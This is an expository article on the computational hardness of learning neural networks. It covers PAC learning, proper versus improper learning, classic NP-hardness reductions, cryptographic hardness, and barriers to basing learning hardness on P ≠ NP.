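# Average-Case Hardness Assumptions and the Intractability of Learning Neural Networks

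## Learning a neural network, and why hard training is not hard learning

Computational learning theory is the branch of theoretical computer science that studies which rules an algorithm can learn from examples in a reasonable amount of time. A neural network is one kind of rule, built from simple units called neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a fixed function to the result. Training a network means choosing the weights so that its outputs match the labels on a set of examples. Engineers successfully train enormous networks, but no known efficient algorithm is guaranteed to succeed for networks in general, and there is strong evidence that none can be, even for quite small networks.

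That evidence is conditional. A typical theorem shows that if an efficient learner existed for a given class of networks, then some other problem that researchers believe is hard would also have an efficient algorithm. The best-known hardness assumption is P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems whose solutions can be checked quickly cannot be solved quickly. P ≠ NP has mostly not been enough to prove that learning is hard. The strongest theorems instead use average-case hardness assumptions, which are conjectures that every efficient algorithm fails on a substantial share of the random instances of some problem. P ≠ NP implies failure only on some instances, which might be very rare.

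Training a neural network is NP-hard, meaning that a fast general method for fitting a given network to given data would yield a fast method for every problem in NP. If P ≠ NP, no such method exists. This does not show that learning is hard, because a learner does not have to train the given network.

### The PAC model

In 1984 Leslie Valiant proposed the definition of learning that the field still uses, probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, surveys the four decades of work that followed. Inputs are strings of n bits or vectors of n real numbers. A hypothesis class is a set of functions from inputs to {0, 1}, such as all depth-2 networks of a given size, where depth 2 means one layer of hidden neurons and then an output neuron. An unknown function f in the class, the target,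 supplies the labels, and an unknown probability distribution D supplies the inputs. The learner sees independent examples (x, f(x)), computes for a while and outputs a rule h. The rule is good enough if, for a fresh x from D,

Pr[h(x) ≠ f(x)] ≤ ε,

and the learner must produce a good enough rule with probability at least 1 − δ. The ε is there because some inputs may be so rare that no sample is likely to contain them. The δ covers the chance of a freakishly unrepresentative sample. An efficient learner runs in time polynomial in n, 1/ε, 1/δ and the size of the target. Its output rule must also be quick to evaluate, since otherwise a learner could simply hand over the raw examples along with an instruction to do an exhaustive search whenever someone wants a prediction.

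A proper learner must output a member of the hypothesis class. If the class is networks with ten hidden neurons, the output must be such a network. An improper learner may output any efficiently computable rule, such as a larger network, a polynomial, or an arbitrary program. Every proper learner also counts as an improper one, so ruling out improper learners is harder than ruling out proper ones.

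The definition so far describes realizable learning, in which some function in the class fits all the labels. In agnostic learning the labels are arbitrary, and the learner must reach error at most OPT + ε, where OPT is the error of the best function in the class. The definition is also distribution-free, because the learner must succeed for every D. A distribution-specific learner need only succeed on a named distribution, such as the Gaussian. A theorem that rules out distribution-free learning may therefore show hardness on only one unusual distribution and leave the Gaussian case open.

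A weak learner only has to do slightly better than random guessing, with error at most 1/2 − 1/p(n) for some polynomial p. In the distribution-free setting, any class with an efficient weak learner also has an efficient strong learner, because boosting can rerun the weak learner on reweighted data and combine the results into an accurate rule. This equivalence can fail when the distribution is fixed, because a weak learner for that distribution may not work on the reweighted data.

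### Examples are cheap, searching is not

A learner spends examples and computing time. For networks of modest size the examples are not the problem, and the argument takes only a few lines. Suppose that a learner manages to find, in a finite class H, some rule that agrees with all m of its examples. A rule with error above ε agrees with a single random example with probability below 1 − ε, and with m independent examples with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| such bad rules. The chance that any of them survives is therefore at most |H|·e^(−εm), and this falls to δ once

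m ≥ (1/ε)·(ln |H| + ln(1/δ)).

The number of examples needed depends on the size of the class only through its logarithm, which is roughly the number of bits needed to write down one member. A network with 100 inputs, ten hidden neurons and one output neuron has 1,021 weights and thresholds. At 32 bits each, they take 32,672 bits, so ln |H| is about 22,600, and about 2.3 million examples suffice for 99% accuracy with 99% confidence. If the weights are real numbers, the class is infinite, but a similar bound holds with ln |H| replaced by the Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way.

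The difficulty is in finding a network that fits the examples. Trying every setting of the weights would mean going through 2^32,672 networks. Servedio makes the same point about the class of all polynomial-size Boolean circuits, which a learner with unlimited time could learn from polynomially many examples. If P equalled NP, a learner could quickly find a fitting rule for every reasonable class, so any proof that learning is hard has to assume at least P ≠ NP.

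### Three classes that are small networks

Learning theorists usually begin with a few classes of functions that are simpler than the networks engineers use. A small neural network can compute any function in these classes.

A halfspace is a single threshold neuron, which outputs 1 when a weighted sum w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ reaches a threshold θ. In the realizable case it is easy to learn, even properly. Each example gives a linear inequality in the unknown weights. A positive example (1, 0, 1) gives w₁ + w₃ ≥ θ, and a negative example (0, 1, 1) gives w₂ + w₃ < θ. Linear programming solves such systems in polynomial time.

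An intersection of m halfspaces outputs 1 when all m halfspaces do. The inputs where it outputs 1 form a region with up to m flat sides. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, writes it as a depth-2 threshold network. The hidden neurons output g₁, …, gₘ, each +1 or −1, and the output neuron computes the sign of g₁ + … + gₘ − (m − 1). That quantity is 1 if every g is +1, and at most −1 otherwise.

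A DNF formula is an OR of ANDs, called terms, for example (x₁ AND x₃ AND NOT x₄) OR (x₂ AND x₅). On inputs of 0 and 1, the first term holds exactly when x₁ + x₃ − x₄ ≥ 2, so it is a halfspace. A DNF formula with k terms is thus a depth-2 network with k hidden neurons, one for each term, and an output neuron that computes their OR. The ReLU neurons used in modern networks, which output max(0, z) for a weighted sum z, also work, since max(0, x₁ + x₃ − x₄ − 1) equals 1 when the first term holds and 0 otherwise.

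An algorithm that improperly learns intersections of k halfspaces can also be used to learn k-term DNF formulas, by flipping the labels before learning and the predictions afterwards. This works because the negation of a k-term DNF formula is an AND of k clauses, where a clause is an OR of variables and negated variables, and every clause is a halfspace.

### Three terms: hard to fit, easy to learn

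*Computational Limitations on Learning from Examples* (Pitt and Valiant, 1988) proved that for every fixed k ≥ 2, no efficient algorithm properly learns k-term DNF formulas unless RP = NP. RP is the class of problems that randomized algorithms can solve in polynomial time with one-sided error, and assuming RP ≠ NP is slightly stronger than assuming P ≠ NP. For k = 3, the proof can start from graph 3-colouring, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether three colours are enough to colour a graph's vertices so that no edge joins two of the same colour.

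A graph can be turned into a set of labelled examples with one variable per vertex. Each vertex i gives a positive example with a 0 in position i and 1s everywhere else. Each edge {i, j} gives a negative example with 0s in positions i and j and 1s everywhere else. Some 3-term DNF formula fits all of these examples if and only if the graph has a valid 3-colouring.

One direction turns a colouring into a formula. For each colour, write a term that is the AND of all variables whose vertices do not have that colour. The positive example for vertex i satisfies the term for i's own colour, because that term omits x_i. The negative example for an edge {i, j} satisfies no term, because such a term would have to omit both x_i and x_j, and i and j have different colours. For a triangle with three differently coloured vertices, the formula is (x₂ AND x₃) OR (x₁ AND x₃) OR (x₁ AND x₂). It accepts the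 positive examples 011, 101 and 110 and rejects the negative examples 001, 010 and 100.

Conversely, to turn a formula into a colouring, we colour each vertex with the number of the first term that its positive example satisfies. If both ends of an edge {i, j} had the same colour, one term would accept both the input whose only 0 is at i and the input whose only 0 is at j. That term could not contain x_i, x_j or any negated variable, so it would also accept the input with 0s only at i and j. That input is a negative example, so the two ends must have different colours.

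To get from fitting to learning, Servedio runs the supposed proper learner on random draws from this finite set of examples, with ε set below one over the number of examples. A single mistake would then exceed the permitted error, so the learner has to find a formula that fits every example if one exists. Checking its output against the examples shows whether the graph has a 3-colouring.

In the data this reduction produces, every positive example has n − 1 ones and every negative example has n − 2. The halfspace x₁ + … + xₙ ≥ n − 1 therefore labels all of them correctly, whatever the graph. A single neuron can compute this halfspace, so the problem is hard only because the learner must output a formula with three terms.

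That halfspace deals only with the data from the reduction. An improper learner has to handle every 3-term DNF formula on every distribution, and Pitt and Valiant show how, crediting the observation to R. Boppana. By the distributive law, an OR of three terms equals an AND of clauses, with one clause for each way of picking a literal (a variable or its negation) from each term:

T₁ OR T₂ OR T₃ equals the AND of all clauses (a OR b OR c), with a from T₁, b from T₂ and c from T₃.

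If some term is true, all of its literals are true, so every clause is true because it contains one of them. If all three terms are false, each contains a false literal, and the clause made of those three literals is false. So every 3-term DNF formula is equivalent to a 3-CNF formula, an AND of clauses with at most three literals each.

There are 2n literals and hence (2n)³ possible clauses, or 8 million for n = 100. The learner treats each clause as a new feature. It starts with the AND of all the clauses and, for every positive example, deletes those that are false on that example. It never deletes a clause that belongs to the target, since those are true on all positive examples. The final AND accepts every positive example because the learner has deleted every clause that is false on any of them. It also rejects every negative example, because at least one clause of the target is false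 there and the learner has kept that clause. The procedure takes one pass over the data and requires no search.

Using sets of clauses instead of three-term DNF formulas raises the bound above on the number of examples. There are at most 3^(3n) three-term DNF formulas, so for n = 100, at 99% accuracy and confidence, the bound is about 33,000 examples. There are up to 2^(8n³) sets of clauses, for which the bound is about 550 million. (Merging clauses that differ only in the order of their literals reduces that by a factor of about six.) Zhao describes this as replacing a computational barrier with a need for more examples, though the number is still polynomial in n. In terms of networks, the learner has swapped three hidden neurons with unknown weights for millions with fixed weights, and it only has to choose which of them to connect to the output.

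The 3-term DNF formulas are a subset of the 3-CNF formulas, yet proper learning is hard for the smaller class and easy for the larger one. A larger class contains more possible targets, but it also gives a proper learner more freedom in what to output, which can outweigh the difficulty of the added targets. Hardness of proper learning therefore need not carry over from small networks to the larger networks that contain them. Hardness of improper learning does carry over, because an improper learner gains no new freedom when the class of targets grows.

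Enlarging the class of allowed outputs does not always help. Pitt and Valiant show that for k ≥ 4 it remains hard to learn k-term DNF formulas when the output may have up to 2k − 3 terms. Alekhnovich, Braverman and colleagues (2007) show in *The Complexity of Properly Learning Simple Concept Classes* that, unless RP = NP, no efficient algorithm learns general DNF formulas by outputting an OR of halfspaces, even if that OR is larger than the target by any polynomial factor. Servedio also reports a result of Ghoshal and Saket that two-term formulas are hard to learn if the output must be a function of k halfspaces, for any constant k. This covers every threshold network with k hidden neurons, whatever function its output neuron computes. Yet two-term formulas are easy to learn as 2-CNF formulas, which for n = 100 takes only 40,000 clauses.

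### Training three neurons

The best-known hardness result for networks themselves also dates from 1988. *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete*, by Blum and Rivest, considers a network with n binary inputs, two hidden threshold neurons that each receive all the inputs, and a threshold output neuron. The problem is to decide whether any weights make the network label a given list of examples correctly. Stephen Judd had already shown that training is NP-complete in general, even if the network has to be right on only two-thirds of the examples, but his networks were irregular and grew with the problem. Blum and Rivest proved that training is NP-complete even for their simple, fixed design.

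Their reduction starts from set splitting, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether a set can be divided into two parts so that no listed subset lies wholly inside either part. Each input has one bit per element. They label the all-zero input positive, every input with a single 1 negative, and every input whose 1s mark exactly the members of a listed subset positive. For example, with elements 1, 2, 3 and subsets {1, 2} and {2, 3}, the positive inputs are 000, 110 and 011, and the negative ones are 100, 010 and 001.

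Suppose that the output neuron computes an AND, so that the network is an intersection of two halfspaces. Given a valid split, each part defines a halfspace with weight −1 on its own elements, weight n on all the others, and threshold −1/2. This halfspace rejects the single-1 inputs of its own part, whose weighted sum is −1. It accepts every listed subset, because each has a member outside the part, and the weight n outweighs all the −1s. Conversely, any two halfspaces that fit the data give a valid split if each element is assigned to a halfspace that rejects its single-1 input. Both halfspaces accept the all-zero input, so neither threshold is above zero. If one halfspace rejected every member of a listed subset separately, their weights would all be below its threshold, and so would the sum of the weights. The halfspace would then reject the subset's input, which is positive, so no listed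 subset can lie entirely in one part.

The output neuron need not compute an AND, however. Without further precautions, the network could fit the data by accepting every input except those with exactly one 1. This takes only two hidden neurons, one testing for at least one 1 and the other for at least two. Blum and Rivest rule this out by adding three input positions and six examples. In the added positions, 101 and 011 are positive, while 100, 010, 001 and 111 are negative. All the other examples have 0s there. Two hidden neurons can then fit the data only as an AND of the required kind.

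Three hidden neurons, however, can fit the examples from any set-splitting problem without one-element subsets, which would make a solution impossible. Two of them are the neurons that count ones, and the third fires when all of the extra positions are 1. The output neuron accepts when the second neuron's output, minus the first's, minus the third's, is at least 0. This network rejects the inputs with a single 1 and the gadget's 111, and it accepts all of the positive examples. Its weights do not depend on the problem. The theorem is thus about a training algorithm that must use exactly two hidden neurons, and its hard cases are no longer hard when the algorithm may use one more.

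Blum and Rivest note that when training is hard on one network, a different network and a different encoding of the input might make it easy. In their example, the output neuron computes the exclusive or (XOR) of the two hidden neurons. Training this network is again NP-complete if inputs may take three values. But whether two linear expressions have the same sign depends only on the sign of their product, which is a quadratic polynomial in the inputs. A single threshold neuron that takes the n inputs and all products of pairs can therefore compute any function that the XOR network can. With 100 binary inputs, that neuron receives 5,050 features, and linear programming finds its weights.

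No one has found a general trick of this kind for the AND version. Blum and Rivest's theorem does not apply if the learner uses a larger network, but that alone does not provide a learning algorithm. Efficient distribution-free algorithms exist for intersections of a few halfspaces with small integer weights. For two arbitrary halfspaces, Alekhnovich and colleagues noted in 2007 that no such algorithm was known, and Servedio's survey lists none either. Blum and Rivest's result does not settle whether one exists.

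More recent work shows that training is still hard when ReLUs replace threshold neurons. *New Complexity-Theoretic Frontiers of Tractability for Neural Network Training* (Brand, Ganian and Rocton, 2026) collects the known results on choosing weights that minimize the total squared error on a data set. The problem is NP-hard even with no hidden neurons. For fully connected networks with one hidden layer, two inputs and two outputs, it is as hard as deciding whether an arbitrary system of polynomial inequalities has a solution. If a single ReLU neuron fits the data perfectly, however, linear programming will find it, so the hardness without hidden neurons comes from data that no setting of the weights fits exactly, which is the agnostic case. Halfspaces behave in the same way. Even if some halfspace is right on 99% of the examples, it is NP-hard to find one that is right on 51%. *NP-Hardness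 of Minimizing Neurons in Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) proves that finding the smallest network is also hard for every fixed input dimension, including a single input.

All of these theorems restrict what the algorithm may output, and Brand and colleagues themselves show that this restriction can matter a great deal. They convert any ReLU architecture of constant size into a larger one of the same depth that is at least as expressive and whose best weights an algorithm can find in polynomial time. The size of the new architecture depends only on the size of the old one.

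### When a hardness result settles the matter

In 1994 Kearns and Valiant, in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata*, stated the standard that the field has since adopted. They wrote that, for practical purposes, the learnability of a class remains unresolved until someone either finds an efficient algorithm or proves that learning is hard even when the learner may output any rule that can be evaluated in polynomial time. They call such a hardness proof representation-independent. Pitt and Valiant's theorem and the hardness results for networks that follow from Judd and from Blum and Rivest are representation-based. Kearns and Valiant do see a use for representation-based results, since the form of the output affects how many examples a learner needs, but someone who wants predictions has no reason to care whether the rule that produces them has three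 terms or 8 million clauses.

By this standard, 3-term DNF formulas are learnable even though fitting them is NP-hard. The clause method takes time n^(O(k)) for k terms, which is not polynomial when k grows with n. For DNF formulas with polynomially many terms, the fastest known distribution-free algorithm, by Klivans and Servedio, takes time exponential in roughly the cube root of n. The NP-hardness results for these formulas all restrict the learner's output, so they don't settle whether a learner with unrestricted output could succeed in polynomial time. The same is true of intersections of two halfspaces.

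To meet this standard, a proof would have to produce labelled examples that some small network labels perfectly but no efficient predictor labels with reliable accuracy. Kearns and Valiant aimed to rule out even predictors that do only slightly better than a coin toss. The colouring and set-splitting reductions cannot produce such examples, because a learner that counts the ones in each input gets nearly all of their labels right. No other reduction from an NP-hard problem has produced them either, and there are formal reasons to doubt that one of the usual kind could.

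## Why P ≠ NP has not been enough

If learning is hard, then P ≠ NP, but no one has proved the converse. The first implication is easiest to see for Boolean circuits, which are networks of AND, OR and NOT gates. Circuits of polynomial size can compute whatever a polynomial-time program can, including the output of any polynomial-size neural network whose weights have a reasonable number of digits. A learner for circuits would therefore learn all of these networks.

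Suppose that P = NP and that a learner has m examples labelled by an unknown circuit of size s. Deciding whether some circuit of size s fits the examples and has a description beginning with a given string of bits is an NP problem, because the learner can check a proposed circuit by running it on the examples. Since P = NP, the learner has a fast algorithm for this problem and can use it to build a fitting circuit bit by bit. It checks whether a fitting description begins with 0, sets the first bit accordingly, and moves on to the second. The finished circuit predicts well if m is large enough for the usual counting bound.

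Cryptography gives an implication from the other side. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to invert on a random input, and if one exists, polynomial-size circuits are hard to learn. This puts the hardness of learning between two better-known conjectures:

one-way functions exist ⇒ polynomial-size circuits are hard to learn ⇒ P ≠ NP.

Learners may use randomness, so the last statement should strictly be RP ≠ NP. The converses of both implications might also hold, but nobody has proved either.

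### Five possible worlds

In 1995 Russell Impagliazzo described five worlds, all consistent with what complexity theorists have proved. They differ in whether NP problems are hard only in the worst case or also on average, meaning on random instances that an efficient algorithm can generate. *Learning Theory in Heuristica and Pessiland* (Nanashima, 2023) sets out what is known about learning in each world.

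| World | What is true there | Learning polynomial-size circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | Every NP problem is easy | Easy |
| Heuristica | Some NP problems are hard in the worst case, but all are easy on average | Easy if a small circuit can generate the inputs, otherwise open |
| Pessiland | Some NP problems are hard on average, but one-way functions do not exist | Easy for random targets and inputs from known, efficient generators, otherwise open |
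| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist, but public-key encryption does not | Hard |
| Cryptomania | Public-key encryption exists | Hard |

P ≠ NP does not exclude Heuristica. Lance Fortnow notes in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that P ≠ NP could be true even if satisfiability solvers and neural networks work well on every problem people care about.

Today's public-key encryption appears to be secure, so most researchers think we live in Cryptomania, where learning is hard. To prove from P ≠ NP alone that learning is hard, someone would have to show that it is also hard in Heuristica and Pessiland, or that those worlds are impossible.

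### Reductions that generate examples

Proofs of hardness from P ≠ NP usually use a reduction. Satisfiability, for example, is the NP-complete problem of deciding whether some setting of the variables makes a given formula true. A reduction from satisfiability to learning is an efficient method for solving satisfiability using any learner. If such a reduction exists and P ≠ NP (again allowing for randomness), then no efficient learner exists.

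In *On Basing Lower-Bounds for Learning on Worst-Case Assumptions* (2008), Applebaum, Barak and Xiao examined what such reductions could achieve when the learner may output any polynomial-size circuit. They assumed that the reduction presents each learning task as a sampler, a small circuit that turns random bits r into a labelled example (x, y).

A Karp reduction turns each formula z into a single sampler. Some polynomial-size circuit labels every example correctly if z is satisfiable, and no polynomial-size circuit predicts the labels well if it is not. One can then decide whether z is satisfiable by running the learner on the sampler's examples and testing the resulting rule on fresh ones. The reduction from 3-colouring to 3-term DNF formulas nearly has this form, with a sampler that picks a random vertex or edge. But when the graph has no 3-colouring, the reduction rules out only 3-term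 DNF formulas, not every polynomial-size circuit.

A Turing reduction may run the learner on many samplers and use the resulting rules in any efficient way, for instance by inspecting their code. It is non-adaptive if it fixes all the samplers before it receives any rule. It has bounded adaptivity if it proceeds in a constant number of rounds, where the samplers in each round may depend on rules from earlier rounds.

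Applebaum and colleagues proved two theorems:

- If a Karp reduction from an NP-complete problem to learning polynomial-size circuits exists, the polynomial hierarchy collapses to its second level.
- If a Turing reduction of bounded adaptivity from an NP-complete problem exists, then any problem in NP that is hard on average yields a one-way function. Pessiland would then be impossible.

The polynomial hierarchy extends NP. In an NP problem, the task is to decide whether there is a solution that passes a quick check. At the second level, the task can be to decide whether there is a choice that works against every possible reply, such as whether there is a circuit of a given size that agrees with another circuit on every input. Each further level adds another alternation between "there is" and "for every". If the hierarchy collapsed to its second level, every problem at a higher level could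 be rewritten as a second-level problem. Complexity theorists consider this very unlikely, though nobody has proved it impossible.

The collapse also follows from non-adaptive Turing reductions that treat the learner's rules as black boxes and evaluate them only on inputs chosen in advance. Both theorems extend to agnostic learning. They also apply to neural networks, because a reduction to learning some class of small networks is also a reduction to learning circuits. Every earlier NP-hardness proof for proper learning that Applebaum and colleagues knew of used a Karp reduction, so the first theorem covers the field's standard method.

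### Predicting labels without a learner

The proof shows that, if one-way functions do not exist, the reduction can do without the learner. Consider a reduction that produces one sampler for each formula z. Split the sampler into two circuits that share the same random bits: X(r) computes the input and Y(r) computes the label. Now suppose that some unknown function f labels all the examples, so that Y(r) = f(X(r)) for every r. To predict the label of an input x, we can look for any random bits r′ with X(r′) = x, and then output Y(r′). This is correct because

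Y(r′) = f(X(r′)) = f(x).

It makes no difference whether r′ is the string that originally produced x.

In the colouring reduction, for example, the random bits encode a vertex or an edge. If an input's only 0s are at positions i and j, we recover the edge {i, j} and label it negative. If its only 0 is at position i, we recover vertex i and label it positive. This predicts every label correctly without finding a colouring, or even knowing whether one exists.

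Recovering suitable random bits may be hard in general. But if one-way functions do not exist, an efficient algorithm can invert X on all but a small fraction of random r. The reduction tests rules on inputs drawn in exactly this way, so the inverter's small failure rate causes only a small prediction error. The rule "invert X, then apply Y" can therefore replace the learner's output.

A PAC learner could not use this rule, because a learner sees only examples, not the sampler. The rule's size also depends on the size of the sampler, whereas the size of a PAC learner's rule may depend only on the size of f. However, the reduction must work with any efficient rule that predicts well, including this one. If a sampler's labels do not follow any suitable function, the inversion rule may predict badly. Testing it on fresh examples reveals this, and one can then report failure, as a learner would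 be allowed to do.

Applebaum and colleagues also explain why attacking f directly would not be enough. If one-way functions do not exist, then neither do pseudorandom functions, but using this fact to predict f from its values would require an efficient way to compute f from z. The reduction guarantees only that a small circuit for f exists. If the reduction could find that circuit, it could use the circuit as the rule, and the learner would be unnecessary.

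In agnostic learning, the same input x can appear with different labels. The inverter therefore has to return a random one of the strings that lead to x, and the rule takes a majority vote over the labels from many such strings. When both labels are almost equally likely, the vote may pick the less likely one, but even the best possible rule is wrong nearly half the time on such an input.

### One-way functions with a public index

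The argument so far has a gap, because deciding satisfiability in the worst case requires an inverter that works for every formula z. If one-way functions do not exist, there is an inverter that works for most z drawn from any efficiently generated distribution, but it may fail on others.

Ostrovsky and Wigderson's notion of an auxiliary-input one-way function captures the difference. It is a family of functions f_z, all efficiently computable from z and x. For every efficient inverter, there must be infinitely many indices z for which it almost always fails to invert f_z(x) for random x, even though it is given z. Different inverters may fail on different indices, so a cryptographer cannot simply choose one index and rely on it to resist them all.

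If auxiliary-input one-way functions do not exist, an inverter works for every z, and the reduction decides every formula. So if satisfiability is hard in the worst case, a reduction from it implies that auxiliary-input one-way functions exist. If satisfiability is also hard on average, we get an ordinary one-way function. We start with a function that draws z from the hard distribution and r at random, then outputs z and X_z(r), where X_z is the input part of the sampler for z. An efficient inverter for this function would let the reduction decide most random formulas, contradicting their hardness. Every efficient algorithm therefore fails to invert the function noticeably often, and standard methods turn such a function into an ordinary one-way function. The second theorem uses this argument to rule out Pessiland.

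When there are several rounds, inversion produces the rules for the first round. The samplers of the second round may include the code of those rules, and later rounds continue the same way. The theorem requires bounded adaptivity because each round can increase the running time by a polynomial factor. The total stays polynomial for a constant number of rounds but can become exponential if the number of rounds grows with n.

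A non-adaptive, black-box reduction to learning becomes a similar reduction to inverting a function. Results from 2006 by Akavia, Goldreich, Goldwasser and Moshkovitz imply that, given such a reduction, a powerful but untrusted prover could convince an efficient verifier, in a short exchange, that a formula is unsatisfiable. The prover can prove that a formula is satisfiable by showing a solution, but if short exchanges of this kind exist for all unsatisfiable formulas, earlier work shows that the hierarchy collapses to its second level.

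For some Karp reductions, the collapse follows from counting bits of information. Suppose that when z is unsatisfiable, no function, however hard to compute, predicts the labels with more than 55% accuracy. Given the input, the label then adds at least 0.9 bits of uncertainty if z is unsatisfiable, but none if z is satisfiable, because in that case the input determines the label. Applebaum and colleagues compare the total uncertainty of the pair (x, y) with that of a pair in which a biased coin replaces the label. A coin that lands heads 77.5% of the time has about 0.77 bits of uncertainty, so (x, y) is the more uncertain pair exactly when z is unsatisfiable. Short interactive proofs can establish which of two samplers has more uncertainty, so the reduction would provide short interactive proofs of unsatisfiability.

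### What the barrier leaves open

The theorems of Applebaum and colleagues limit the kinds of argument that could prove that P ≠ NP implies the hardness of learning. They do not show that the implication is false. If one-way functions exist, learning is hard and the implication is trivially true, so disproving it unconditionally would require proving that one-way functions do not exist.

Fully adaptive Turing reductions remain possible, and so do reductions that do not supply examples through a sampler. Applebaum and colleagues consider samplers the most natural choice, though, because PAC learning assumes independent examples from a distribution. A proof might also avoid reductions to a learner.

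The theorem on bounded adaptivity is also weaker evidence than the one on Karp reductions. If a reduction would collapse the polynomial hierarchy, that is a reason to think it does not exist. A reduction with bounded adaptivity would instead rule out Pessiland, a result that most researchers would welcome and probably believe. The theorem therefore shows that finding such a reduction would be at least as hard as solving a famous open problem in cryptography, but gives little reason to think that none exists.

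The theorems don't rule out worst-case assumptions in general, either. If auxiliary-input one-way functions exist, learning is hard even when inputs are uniformly random and the learner can query the label of any input. Ostrovsky and Wigderson showed that these functions exist if some problem without an efficient randomized algorithm has a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The discrete logarithm problem, on which several encryption schemes rely, yields such proofs, so its worst-case hardness would make improper learning hard. It is difficult, however, to reach the same conclusion from the hardness of an NP-complete problem.

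It is also unclear whether hardness of learning implies that auxiliary-input one-way functions exist. Xiao (2009), in *On basing ZK ≠ BPP on the hardness of PAC learning*, constructed an oracle, an imaginary subroutine available to every algorithm, relative to which learning is hard but no such functions exist. For each n-bit string z, the construction includes a function R_z, which is completely random with probability 2^(−n/2) and otherwise always 0. For n = 100, roughly 2^50 of the 2^100 functions are random. A learner that sees examples of one of these does not know z and has little chance of finding it by searching. An inverter, however, receives a description of the function it has to invert, including any such z, and the oracle is powerful enough to let it invert the function from that description. Proofs that still work when every algorithm can call an oracle are said to relativize,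 so no relativizing proof can show that hardness of learning in general implies auxiliary-input one-way functions.

### NP-hardness from too few examples

In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness*, Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2025) did prove NP-hardness for learners that may output any efficient rule, by limiting the number of examples. They construct a class of functions that is easy to learn from many examples, but that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn from few examples unless RP = NP. A learner with unlimited time could learn the class from those few examples.

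Let φ be a formula with n variables, and let Sol(φ) be its first satisfying assignment in alphabetical order, or all zeros if it has none. An error-correcting code Enc stretches this assignment to cn bits, for a constant c, in such a way that an efficient decoder can recover it even if a small constant fraction of the bits are wrong. The class contains one function for each φ:

f_φ(ψ, i) = bit i of Enc(Sol(φ)) if ψ = φ, and 0 otherwise.

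An input therefore consists of a formula and a position. If the formula is the hidden one, the label reveals one bit of its encoded solution. Otherwise, the label is 0.

This class has Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension 1, the smallest value possible for a class with more than one function, because no two inputs can receive all four combinations of labels. If the two inputs contain different formulas, no function in the class labels both of them 1. If they contain the same formula ψ, every function other than f_ψ labels both 0, so the class produces at most two combinations.

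A learner with unlimited time needs only one positive example. That example contains φ, so the learner can search all 2^n assignments for the first solution and then knows f_φ exactly. If it sees no positive example, it outputs the constant 0. For 99% accuracy with 99% confidence, 461 examples are enough for any n, because they would almost certainly include a positive input if such inputs had a total probability of at least 1%.

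A fast learner can avoid the search by memorizing. Its hypothesis outputs 1 on the inputs the learner has seen with label 1, and 0 on everything else. Since f_φ has at most cn positive inputs, this learner can produce at most 2^(cn) hypotheses. With n = 100 and c = 4, the counting bound gives about 28,000 examples for the same accuracy and confidence. The number of examples and the running time both grow in proportion to n.

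For the lower bound, suppose that an efficient algorithm learns the class to a small constant error from m examples. The following procedure uses it to decide whether φ is satisfiable:

1. Choose m random positions i₁, …, i_m and form the inputs (φ, i₁), …, (φ, i_m).
2. Guess a label for each input and run the learner on the result.
3. Evaluate the learner's rule at all cn positions of φ, and decode the resulting string to get an assignment.
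4. Check whether the assignment satisfies φ. If not, try the next combination of guesses.

If φ is satisfiable, one of the 2^m combinations contains the true labels. On that combination the learner receives a correctly labeled sample of f_φ, so with high probability its rule is correct at nearly all positions. The decoder then corrects the remaining errors and recovers the solution. If φ is unsatisfiable, no assignment passes the check, so the procedure never wrongly accepts.

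With ten examples there are 1,024 combinations to try, and with 100 there are about 10^30. If the number of examples m is at most k·log₂ n for a constant k, there are at most n^k combinations, and the procedure takes polynomial time. So unless RP = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn this class from O(log n) examples. This holds whatever form the learner's output takes, since the procedure only evaluates it.

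Blanc and colleagues combine this with the easy direction to characterize RP = NP in terms of learning. They consider classes whose members an efficient algorithm could list using an NP solver, which include nearly every class that learning theorists study. RP = NP holds exactly when every such class has a polynomial-time learner whose sample size is at most a constant multiple of the class's Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension. They also derived a sharper version, in which some constant multiple of n examples is still too few, but it assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that OpenAI refuted this hypothesis in October 2026. The version based on RP ≠ NP does not depend on it.

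Their proof can take the form of a non-adaptive, black-box Turing reduction, the kind that Applebaum and colleagues showed would collapse the polynomial hierarchy. It avoids that result because it works only for learners that draw few examples. In this form, the guesses become samplers with made-up labels, and none of the samplers follows a function in the class. With enough samplers, however, one is likely to produce m examples whose labels all happen to agree with f_φ. A learner that sees only those m examples has to answer as if f_φ were the target. By contrast, inverting the sampler would also reproduce its made-up labels at the other positions, which do not encode a solution. A learner that draws many more examples would encounter those labels too, and the reduction would then have no guarantee about its output.

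Because of the same limit on examples, the result does not show hardness of learning in the ordinary sense, where a PAC learner may draw polynomially many examples, enough to solve this problem by memorizing. The result also does not extend to ordinary classes of neural networks. Each f_φ is a DNF formula with at most cn terms, one for each positive input, so it is also a small depth-2 network. But the class of all depth-2 networks of that size has a much larger Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension, so O(log n) examples would be too few even for a learner with unlimited time.

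### Limiting the size of the rule

Another way to avoid the barrier is to limit the size of the learner's output but allow it almost any form. In 2022 Shuichi Hirahara proved that it is NP-hard, under randomized reductions, to distinguish data that a short program labels correctly from data that no slightly longer program can predict. The short program computes a linear function, but the longer one may be any program, so this result is closer to improper learning than the results on DNF formulas are. The inversion argument does not apply because the rule it uses contains the sampler and the inverter, which may make the rule too long.

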